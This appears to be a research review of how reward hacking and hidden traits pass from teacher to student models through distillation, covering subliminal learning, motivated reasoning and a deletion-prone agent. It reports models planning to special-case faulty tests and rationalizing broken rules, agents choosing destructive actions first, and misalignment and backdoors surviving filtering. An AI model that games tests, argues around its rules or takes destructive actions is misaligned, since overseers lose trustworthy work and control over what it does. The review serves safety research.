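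In the problem about the smallest of three integers, GPT-4o-mini noticed the faulty test and wrote that it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It decided to implement the correct logic first, and its answer was a single correct line of code. Another problem asked for the largest of three integers, with a test that expected 10 when one of the numbers was 30. GPT-4o-mini planned to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but then wrote code that always returns the largest. The answer is honest only because the model didn't carry out its plan. A student that learned to plan this way and followed its plans more reliably would hack.

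Most of the traces were less suspicious. When a reader asked for a random sample of ten, the researchers judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. One of the innocent traces explained the formula for the sum of a geometric progression.

### Why honest answers could increase hacking

Deleting the prompt changes which parts of a trace the student considers unlikely. Suppose GPT-4o-mini gives a remark about passing the tests a probability of one half when the prompt tells it to pass them, and one in fifty when there is no such instruction. The remark then adds 0.7 to the loss in standard training, but 3.9 once the prompt is deleted. To reduce that larger loss, the student has to learn to bring up tests unasked, whereas in standard training it can learn to talk about them when told to pass them.

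A simple model shows how this could outweigh the honest answers. Suppose a student's reasoning dwells on passing the tests in a fraction $c$ of its attempts, that a fraction $u$ of those attempts end in a hack, and that it never hacks otherwise. Its hacking rate is then

$$h = c\,u.$$

Training on honest answers lowers $u$. If it also raises $c$ by a larger factor, hacking increases. The table gives an invented example of two students that both start with $u = 80\%$. Both kinds of training halve $u$, but only training without the prompt changes $c$. It moves $c$ to 50%, the share of traces in the real data that mentioned the tests.

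| Student | Hacking rate before training | After training with the prompt | After training without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom thinks about the tests ($c = 5\%$) | 4% | 2% | 20% |
| Often thinks about the tests ($c = 40\%$) | 32% | 16% | 20% |

The first student hacks five times as often after training without the prompt. The second hacks less than it did at the start, because it already thought about the tests and mainly learned to answer honestly when thinking about them. It still hacks more than it would have after standard training.

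A student that copied these demonstrations perfectly would never hack, since none of them contains a hack. The student learns to hack this way only if it copies imperfectly, picking up the teacher's focus on tests faster than it learns to avoid hacking. One reader of the post expected much longer training to eventually push the hacking rate below its starting point, perhaps towards zero. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a short fine-tuning run on a small dataset is riskier than longer training.

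### Results on other models

Azarbal and colleagues also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest traces. After training without the prompt, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked at high rates. Every model still hacked more after training without the prompt than after standard training. This is the pattern in the table above, although the researchers did not measure how often each model's reasoning focused on the tests before training.

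They ran this test to see whether subliminal learning was the cause. The hack-encouraging prompt might have left faint statistical patterns in GPT-4o-mini's text that only a model with the same starting weights would absorb. Comparing the two kinds of training on GPT-4o-mini alone could not rule this out, because both would include the same patterns and the prompt might mask their effect in one. But subliminal learning generally depends on a shared base model, so if it were the whole cause, the effect should have disappeared in the other models.

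The effect didn't disappear, and a more obvious explanation for it is that many of the traces openly discuss passing tests. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the traces, so Azarbal and colleagues allow that subliminal learning may have added to it there.

### Objections to the experiment

Some readers suspected that the data still contained hacks, since a language model judge had labelled it. The researchers answered that 146 examples are few enough to check by hand. They had read many of them and searched for words such as "incorrect" and "test". This turned up two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which they removed before training. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasons and then picks one of two programs. That version needs no judge because the researchers already know which program is the hack.

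The multiple-choice result is the better answer, because hand-checking can also miss hacks. But a few missed hacks would probably not explain the increase. Two or three in 146 would be a contamination rate of about 2%, and in Countdown-Code, students trained on data with a 1.2% rate had near-zero hacking until RL began. This comparison is only suggestive, since the models and tasks differ.

Another reader pointed out that filtering can change which problems are in the data. If a model hacks some problems almost every time, removing the hacks removes those problems. The remaining problems may be ones where hacking makes little sense, so the model goes no further than talking about it. Training on such talk could then make the student more likely to hack problems where hacking is easier.

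Sampling ten attempts per problem largely answers this objection. A problem that the model hacks 90% of the time would drop out of the data 90% of the time with a single attempt, but only 35% of the time with ten independent attempts, because all ten would have to be hacks. A problem that the model hacks half the time would almost never drop out. The reader had given an 80% chance that sampling this way would at least halve the effect in models other than GPT-4o-mini, without realising that the researchers had already done it.

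The same reader suggested removing every trace that states an intention to pass the tests. Azarbal and colleagues predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by 40% in GPT-4o-mini and by 70% in the other models. These forecasts show how much of the effect the researchers attributed to the visible reasoning.

The researchers described the training and test distributions as identical because they drew both sets of problems from one source. A commenter replied that leaving out hacks during training but not during testing makes the two different. The commenter is right, but any developer who filters demonstrations creates the same difference, so the result is no less relevant to distillation.

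A stronger criticism, though the main result doesn't depend on it, is that one of the post's most striking comparisons is unfair. Training on honest answers alone, without the prompt, produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on hacks alone. But the standard training included the prompt, an instruction to special-case solutions, so the model may have learned to hack when instructed to rather than in general. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained a model on hacks without the prompt. This caused the most hacking of all, so honest answers are still much safer than hacks.

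The most important missing experiment is to train a student on the code without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the honest programs would have to be responsible, and if it didn't, the reasoning would be the likely cause. Readers also proposed rewriting the reasoning, or leaving it in the text but excluding its tokens from the loss. The researchers agreed that training on answers alone and rewriting the reasoning would both be valuable. The reasoning is the best explanation so far, but it won't be established until someone runs such a test.

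### What the student learns from the reasoning

Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, saw the result as support for the idea that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, not just the final outcome. On this view, GPT-4o-mini became more likely to consider cheating because considering cheating was part of how it had reached the answers that training reinforced.

One commenter distinguished two claims about training on a reasoning trace. Training clearly makes the model more likely to write the same line of reasoning again. It is less clear that training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text, because the weights may change in some easier way that yields the same words. The experiment supports only the first claim, but that is enough to matter for distillation, where the student did not produce the text it learns from. Imitating GPT-4o-mini's traces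 made GPT-4o hack more.

The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. Their setup combined a prompt that asked for hacks with a filter that removed them, and few developers would do both. But developers do sometimes give a teacher instructions that the student never sees, as Wang and colleagues did in their rubric experiment. A milder prompt could have a similar effect if it made the teacher reason at length about how someone would score its work. The direction of the change also matters, since *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports less gaming after the opposite swap, from a prompt that discourages misbehaviour to one that permits it.

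A small increase in hacking could also become a large one if the model is then trained with RL on a flawed proxy reward, as happened in Countdown-Code. Azarbal and colleagues stopped at SFT. One reader asked what would happen if they continued with RL and kept removing the hacks, which would show whether the hacking persists when it isn't rewarded.

### Teachers that argue their way around rules

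A student model can also learn to make excuses from its teacher's reasoning. In *motivated reasoning*, a model starts with the answer it favours and looks for ways to justify it. This can lead to hacking because a model that has learned it should not edit the tests may still conclude that a particular edit doesn't count.

RL can create this habit when it rewards behaviour that conflicts with rules the model has already learned. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that were first trained to follow a set of rules and then rewarded for answering harmful requests. The models still remembered the rules but interpreted them so narrowly that the rules no longer applied. One model, given a harmful request rewritten as mathematics, reasoned that it could answer without breaking its rule against causing serious harm, and did so. The model gpt-oss-20b, which had not been trained on the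 rules, often gave no justification. Earlier work had found similar rationalizing when the rules were in the prompt.

Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, tested whether a student can acquire the habit by SFT, without going through RL itself. The experiment used two teachers. One was the original Qwen3.5-9B, and the other was a variant trained to favour gambles over guaranteed outcomes, which sometimes rationalized its choices. Each teacher generated three datasets:

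- dilemmas in which either the gamble or the guaranteed option was allowed;
- dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option;
- a mixture of 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule.

Koghuashvili trained one Qwen3.5-9B student on each of the six datasets, using both the reasoning and the final answers. The students of the original model serve as controls. If training on dilemmas were enough to make a model rationalize, these students should rationalize too.

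Students trained on the variant's traces learned to rationalize breaking the rule. Koghuashvili confirmed the transfer in students from two other model families, Gemma 4 12B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so the student does not need to share the teacher's base model. This is stronger evidence on that point than Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, in which all the students came from OpenAI.

The habit could transfer even from the dilemmas in which both options were allowed. None of those answers broke a rule, so even a perfectly accurate filter for violations would have removed nothing. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, the researchers had to remove hacks to get clean data.

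This could happen in at least two ways. The student may have learned how the teacher argues for the option it prefers, then argued the same way when a rule prohibited that option. Or it may have learned only to prefer gambles and come up with its own excuses when that preference conflicted with a rule, much as models do when RL rewards them for breaking one. Training a student on the teacher's choices without its reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. If that student rationalized just as much, deleting the reasoning from demonstrations would not prevent the problem.

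Choosing a forbidden gamble is not a reward hack, and these dilemmas are far simpler than a long programming task. The closest equivalent for hacking would be a teacher that learned through RL to put passing the tests above everything else, and whose demonstrations came only from tasks with sound tests. Every answer would be honest, but its students might still learn to favour whatever passes, and to find reasons for it when the tests are wrong.

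## How a trait passes through data that does not show it

In the reasoning experiments, a careful reader could find the trait in the traces, because the teachers wrote about passing tests or argued for gambles. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, such as lists of numbers.

### The number experiments

The researchers told a model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only completions in a strict numerical format, such as "285, 574, 384". Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these completions, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many ways.

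The student chose owls far more often than before. *Nature* published the study in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Those control students had also trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone does not explain the preference. Training on code written by the teacher had the same effect.

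Misalignment passed to students in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In a version closer to everyday distillation, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers and harmless reasoning. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

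Cloud and colleagues then searched the data for signs of the traits. They read many examples themselves, asked language models to classify them, and put examples in models' prompts to see whether the traits would emerge. None of these methods detected the traits reliably.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5. A reader suggested that this might be because the two models split numbers into tokens differently. Cloud and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano share a tokenizer, yet traits do not pass between them. Traits do pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. This kind of transfer therefore matters most to developers who train a model on the outputs of its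 earlier versions or of closely related models.

Some traits passed imprecisely or not at all, even between identical models. The researchers could not transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and students trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher sometimes came to like other birds too. The researchers also doubted that a student could learn something as specific as a long password. If reward hacking behaves similarly, a student might more often use a trick it already knows, but would be unlikely to learn a new one. Cloud and colleagues warn that training on harmless-looking reasoning from a reward-hacking teacher could produce reward-hacking students, but they did not test this.

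### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a shared starting point matters. It rests on four assumptions:

- The teacher and student start from the same weights, $\theta_0$.
- The teacher takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce a loss, on some loss $L_T$.
- The student takes one small step of gradient descent to match the teacher's outputs, on any set of inputs.
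- The student sees the teacher's exact numerical outputs, with nothing filtered out.

Under these conditions, the student's step cannot increase $L_T$, and it will normally reduce it.

The proof is short when the student minimises squared error. Let $f(\theta)$ be the list of the network's outputs on all the training inputs, and let $D$ be the teacher's small change in weights. The Jacobian $J$ is a matrix that records how much each output changes per unit change in each weight, so

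$$f(\theta_0 + D) \approx f(\theta_0) + J D.$$

The student minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(\theta) - f(\theta_0 + D)\rVert^2$. At $\theta_0$ the gradient of this loss is $-J^\top J D$, so with learning rate $\eta$ the student's step is

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J D.$$

Its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$D \cdot \Delta = \eta\, D^\top J^\top J D = \eta\, \lVert J D \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

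The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if $JD = 0$, which means the teacher's change had no first-order effect on any output the student sees.

The teacher's change was itself a gradient step, $D = -\epsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, so the student's step changes $L_T$ by about

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J D \rVert^2.$$

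If the teacher acquired its preference for owls by training on the sentence "My favourite animal is the owl", the student's loss on that sentence also falls, even though the student was trained only on numbers.

A made-up network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is $a$, and its only output is $a + 2b$. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $a$ to 0.1, so its output also rises to 0.1. The student is then trained only to match that output. Its $b$ increases twice as fast as its $a$, because $b$ affects the output twice as much. Training stops at $a = 0.02$ and $b = 0.04$, where the two outputs match. The student has acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference, and its $b$ has changed even though the teacher's $b$ stayed at 0. If the student were also trained to match a second output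 with a different mix of $a$ and $b$, it would acquire the whole preference.

The argument does not hold if the student and teacher have different base models. The gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between the models, not just $JD$, so the student's step need not move it toward the trait. The theorem does not rule out transfer between different base models, and the evidence that such transfer usually fails comes from experiments.

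### Beyond a single step

One reader objected that the theorem is weak, because a student could satisfy it while moving almost at right angles to the teacher's change. Cloud and colleagues agreed that they would not have predicted their results from the theorem alone, but argued that ruling out every step in the wrong direction is still informative.

Transfer can be close to zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained image classifiers to recognize both handwritten digits and clothing, then taught these teachers to confuse trousers with sandals. The students learned to copy only the teachers' outputs for digits. With narrow, fully connected networks, the student confused the two about 41% as often as its teacher. With convolutional networks, which process an image patch by patch, the student did not pick up the confusion. The convolutional networks handled the two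 tasks separately enough that the digit outputs contained almost no trace of the teacher's change.

Real training also takes thousands of steps, and $J$ changes as the weights move. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the pull towards the teacher lasts. The teacher recognized handwritten digits and had three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student trained only on those three outputs, using images of random noise. It still recognized digits with an average accuracy of 55% over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

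At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would have improved its digit recognition. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they removed the shared component from each step, the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy fell to 10%. The shared component, though small at each step, had accounted for almost all of the transfer.

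### What carries the trait

The theorem shows that a signal can exist but does not identify it. Researchers have proposed three carriers for language models:

- **Entangled tokens** are words and numbers whose probabilities rise and fall together.
- **Divergence tokens** are the points in a text where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens.
- **A steering vector** is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal activations, shifts its behaviour in one direction.

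| Proposed carrier | What should stop the transfer | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Entangled tokens | Removing the numbers linked to the trait | Putting those numbers in a prompt brings out the trait |
| Divergence tokens | Excluding those positions from training | Most of the data carries little signal |
| One steering vector | Removing that direction from the activations | Traits that no such vector can produce do not pass |

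*It's Owl in the Numbers*, by Zur, Loftus and colleagues, proposes that a trait can pass through entangled tokens, which are tokens whose probabilities rise together. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents them in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so it cannot adjust each one independently. A teacher that favours "owl" may therefore also write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" becomes more likely to say "owl".

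Two results support this explanation. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the share of answers naming cats as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%, and the numbers linked to an animal usually appeared more often in the data used to train a preference for that animal. But discarding tokens to which the teacher gave a probability below 5% reduced the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano only from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens cannot fully explain the effect.

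A stronger objection comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who proposed divergence tokens in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). They found that a trait still passed when they trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with it. By contrast, Nief, Fu and colleagues report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that excluding the divergence tokens from training eliminated the effect. A trait can therefore pass without entanglement, although entanglement may be enough in some cases. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers set the degree of entanglement by hand in an artificial setup. A preference for a number leaked only when its output was entangled with others.

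Part of the disagreement is over what entanglement means. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) points out that two tokens may vary together in a model's answers, or have similar output vectors, without one controlling the other. The tokenizer also matters. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens in that model and has no single output vector to compare with the one for "owl".

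Divergence tokens fit the theorem well, since they mark where the teacher's change visibly affects its output. But they only locate the signal in the data, and do not explain why a student that learns to write those numbers should also show a preference for owls.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a trait passes through data that does not show it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured how a system prompt such as "You love cats" shifted the teacher's average activations and treated that shift as a steering vector. Training gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers kept the prompt but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. When they replaced the prompt with the vector, students still acquired the trait. Removing the student's own vector after training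 eliminated more than half of the trait.

This account predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in each of three models and found that students generally learned to like the animals whose steering vectors could directly change a model's preference. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students learned none of those preferences.

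This also explains why a trait fails to pass between different base models. A vector that makes a model prefer cats also changes the numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. Steering OLMo with its own vectors made it worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly steered Qwen had written.

Blank and colleagues also argue that entanglement cannot explain how the student uses its preference, since a student that has learned to prefer cats never names them as its *least* favourite animal. But one reader of Cloud and colleagues' post found that GPT-4.1 nano, after training on owl numbers, named the owl as its least favourite animal about 1% of the time, up from almost never. It also said "owl" more often when asked for any three-letter word. Some of the measured preference may therefore be just a greater tendency to say "owl".

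The steering-vector account may not cover every model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) compared students of steered teachers with students of prompted teachers, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of steered teachers copied the vector closely, even at the layer where the researchers had applied it. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without copying the vector. However, the researchers derived their vectors from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", not from the teacher's system prompt, so the comparison could have missed a different vector that the students learned. Stronger evidence against the account is that they also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on data from a prompted teacher.

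Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful, as it might be if a model with a preference for cats wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student, which should weaken meaningful associations but create new accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, so accidental associations in the weights probably produce much of the signal.

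Of the three explanations, a steering vector is the best-supported account of what the student learns, at least in the models Blank and colleagues tested. It is compatible with divergence tokens, which could be the places where the vector affects the text.

### How easily the effect disappears

Subliminal learning in language models depends heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only weights added to the model, and varied the number of added weights through a setting called the rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights in three models, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately.

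How strongly a student shows an inherited trait also depends on its prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student was trained on data from a teacher that favored wolves. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model named them in 8.9%. A developer who tests a student without its training prompt could miss most of an inherited trait.

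The theorem covers full training but allows the pull to be arbitrarily small, so these results do not contradict it. They also do not show that full training is always safe, since Kitkana and Arora's digit students inherited a trait without any LoRA weights. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT-4.1 students through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Results also vary between laboratories. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's prompted students of Llama 3.1 chose the target animal almost every time.

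### How much of a trait passes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how a student's share of a trait grows with the trait's strength in its teacher. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests by subtracting between 5% and 25% of a steering vector, which was the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student with the same base model trained on the answers.

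For each model, the researchers counted how many of 100 harmful requests it answered. They defined the transfer ratio as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's rate} - \text{control student's rate}}{\text{steered teacher's rate} - \text{original teacher's rate}},$$

where the control student trained on answers from the original teacher. A ratio of 0 means no transfer, and 1 means that the student changed as much as its teacher.

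| Share of vector subtracted | Llama-2-7B: teacher, student | $\tau$ | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher, student | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1%, 2% | – | 4%, 6% | – |
| 10% | 14%, 1% | −0.08 | 23%, 12% | 0.32 |
| 15% | 45%, 5% | 0.07 | 59%, 25% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 94%, 25% | 0.25 | 83%, 41% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 97%, 33% | 0.32 | 92%, 60% | 0.61 |

The Llama student changed little until its teacher was answering nearly every harmful request, while the Qwen student changed steadily. In both models, the student picked up a larger share of the trait as the teacher got worse, so a test on a mildly flawed teacher could underestimate the risk from a badly flawed one.

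The data in this experiment may not have been free of the trait. The prompts were harmless, but the researchers removed only broken or repetitive answers, so the remaining answers could have been noticeably more compliant in tone. They also did not steer the teachers with a random vector as a control, so some of the students' loss of caution could have come from training on a disturbed model's text rather than from the refusal vector specifically.

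If hacking passed to students at similar ratios, most students would hack less than their teachers. A developer who planned to use RL next would still have reason to worry, since RL can amplify even a low hacking rate.

### Sampled text and full probabilities

A student needs far less data to inherit a trait when it sees all of its teacher's token probabilities rather than only the sampled tokens. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a known steering vector and trained each student to recover it from number sequences. With full probabilities, a few hundred sequences were enough for near-perfect recovery. With sampled tokens alone, recovery was still well short of that after tens of thousands of sequences.

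The theorem's algebra helps explain the difference. When the student learns from probabilities, its first step is proportional to $FD$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[J^\top \Lambda J\right], \qquad \Lambda = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top,$$

and $p$ is the vector of token probabilities at each position. The inner product $D^\top F D$ is again never negative. But $F$ distorts the teacher's change, magnifying the parts that strongly affect the numbers and shrinking the rest. If $\lambda$ measures how strongly $F$ responds in one direction, then after $k$ steps the student has recovered a fraction

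$$1 - (1 - \eta\lambda)^k$$

of the teacher's change in that direction. With enough steps it recovers all of it, as long as $\lambda$ is above zero.

Sampling tokens adds random noise, whose variance in that direction is about $\lambda/N$ with $N$ tokens. Long training undoes the distortion by dividing by $\lambda$, which divides the variance by $\lambda^2$ and leaves an error of about $1/(N\lambda)$. A direction with a hundredth of the $\lambda$ therefore needs a hundred times as many tokens to reach the same error. More passes over the same data don't reduce this error, because the noise stays the same, but new samples do, even if they answer the same prompts.

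The students' task was unusually easy because they adjusted only one vector, in the same layers where the teacher's vector had been. Still, the result suggests that open-weight teachers could pass on more hidden traits than commercial teachers whose users can see only their text.

### When the student writes the text

Askin and colleagues found that misalignment can also pass to a student through on-policy distillation, even though the student never imitates text that the teacher wrote. They made teachers misaligned by fine-tuning them on harmful responses to one kind of request, such as for medical advice or critiques of sports articles. Students started from the original, aligned model and trained on harmless prompts by SFT, full-distribution matching or on-policy distillation. For the first two methods, which use the teacher's text, another model first removed any misaligned responses.

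The table gives the share of the students' answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over four Llama-3.1-8B teachers. The original model's rate was 6.7%, and the teachers' average was 83.3%. The figures in brackets show how much of that gap each student closed.

| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.6% (66%) | 25.6% (25%) |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% (79%) | 24.5% (23%) |
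| Full-distribution matching | 71.5% (85%) | 31.8% (33%) |

Misalignment passed more strongly under on-policy distillation than under SFT on everyday prompts, but about equally on mathematics problems. The mathematics results are the better measure of subliminal learning, because answers to everyday prompts about health or money can more easily contain a subtle slant that a filter might miss.

In experiments on Qwen3-14B, the on-policy students became just as misaligned when Askin and colleagues removed misaligned answers before each update, which discarded 15 to 20% of the samples. They did this to test whether the misalignment came from the teacher reinforcing misaligned answers that the students occasionally wrote.

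The theorem suggests why. When two models are very close, the forward and reverse KL are both approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}D^\top F D$, where $D$ is the difference in their weights. The first on-policy step is therefore also proportional to $FD$ on average, with $F$ computed on the student's own text. The student moves towards the teacher because of the scores the teacher gives to harmless words, whoever wrote them.

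### What the teacher and the data each determine

In ordinary SFT, the same teacher model writes the text and supplies the trait, so its influence is hard to separate from the data's. Distillation can use one model's text and another's probabilities. With Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues combined two misaligned models this way, one that had learned to give harmful medical tutoring and another that had learned to write misleading summaries about sports.

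When the medical tutor was the teacher, students gave misaligned answers to 52.8% of test questions after training on the tutor's own text and 51.7% after training on the sports model's text. When the sports model was the teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own text and 12.8% on the medical tutor's. The pattern across question types also followed the teacher. On medical tutoring questions, students of the medical tutor gave misaligned answers more than 60% of the time whichever text they trained on, while students of the sports model did so less than 9% of the time.

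Misalignment spread more readily to new subjects than to new kinds of task. A student whose teacher gave bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary. If hacking follows the same pattern, a teacher that games programming tests might affect its student's work on other kinds of programming more than the student's answers to questions about programming.

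How much misalignment students inherited depended mainly on the data. The mathematics set provided more than six times as many examples per pass as the everyday prompts, but students trained on it became much less misaligned. The misalignment rate still rose to 21.8% when students matched the teacher's probabilities on the mathematics dataset's reference solutions, which the teacher had not written. Replacing a flawed teacher's text with clean text can therefore reduce what a student inherits, but may not eliminate it if the teacher still supplies the probabilities.

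### Reversing the transfer

The same methods can remove misalignment. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on aligned responses to one kind of request at a time, and in most cases misalignment fell almost to zero, whatever kind of request had caused it. Distillation from an aligned teacher on everyday prompts also restored models nearly to their original state under all three training methods. Distillation could repair a student even when it used the harmful text that had misaligned the student, because the student learned from the aligned teacher's probabilities rather than from the text alone.

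Training repaired students more completely than it corrupted them, since students of misaligned teachers never became quite as misaligned as their teachers. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive safety training made them easier to realign. The same may not be true of reward hacking. The misalignment in these experiments came from brief fine-tuning, whereas a model that has learned to hack through long RL on a flawed proxy reward may have no equally strong habit of honest work to return to.

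Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* that on-policy distillation can pass on a hidden behaviour planted in the teacher. The teacher therefore has to be aligned even in situations that its developer did not test.

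## Which habits survive filtering, within and across model families

Developers usually have a teacher model do ordinary work rather than generate lists of numbers. They then remove the traces that contain something they don't want and train a student on the rest. In 2026 several groups tested this process by taking a teacher with a bad habit, filtering out the visible instances, and checking whether the student still picked up the habit.

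### An agent that deletes too readily

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, worked with agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Their main teacher and student both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiment had five stages:

1. They fine-tuned the teacher on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam.
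2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never call for deletion, such as listing files or producing reports.
3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "delet", "purg", "wipe", "clean" and "trash".
4. The student trained on the remaining plans.
5. The researchers gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service. They recorded whether its first substantive action was destructive or milder, like suspending the account.

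The original Llama model chose a destructive action first in 1.2% of trials, and the student did so in 35.5%.

The teacher's habit was strong enough to show up on harmless tasks. When asked to record the outcome of an incident review, the teacher planned to delete the review file, and the filter removed that plan. In a typical plan that passed the filter, the teacher instructed the agent to record test results with the report tool.

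The 35.5% is an average over three runs of the whole process with different random seeds. The rates in individual runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%. A developer who ran the process once might have got the 8.8% student and concluded that the filter had mostly worked. The table gives the rates for other combinations of models.

| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Student after training | Individual runs |
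|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

The habit also passed between larger models that shared a base. With Qwen2.5-14B as both teacher and student, the rate rose from 3.8% to 33.1%, and with the 32B version it rose from 6.6% to 22.8%.

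### How much of the rise is the habit itself

Part of the increase comes from the student learning to commit to one action immediately, a habit that isn't specific to deletion. The teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually called one tool, while the original model wrote about 65 words and called three or four. A student that learns to plan this way will sometimes pick a destructive action when it would otherwise have investigated first.

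Dang and colleagues measured this effect with two control teachers. One was trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the *format-matched* control, was trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. Students of the random-task teacher acted destructively first in 16.4% of trials, and students of the format-matched teacher did so in 6.9%. Both rates were well above the original 1.2%.

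The researchers then built an environment that carried out each action and showed the agent the result, for up to eight turns. Agents could look things up without penalty before acting, which removed most of the side effect.

| Model | First scored action was destructive | Episode ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 8B | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
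| Student of the format-matched teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The best estimate of the inherited habit's size is the 20.0-percentage-point gap in first actions between the last two rows. The 34.3-point rise in the single-turn test is an overestimate.

The measured effect also depends on how many harmless alternatives a test offers, because an inherited habit can be hard to detect when every model does badly. With only one alternative, the original model chose destruction in 77.2% of trials and the student in 82.7%. With five, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%.

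Students mostly still obeyed explicit prohibitions. When the prompt forbade destruction, as in a task involving an account under a legal hold, the rate of destructive actions stayed between 0 and 3% in every case but one, where it was 14.1%. The training had changed the students' default behavior more than their tendency to follow instructions.

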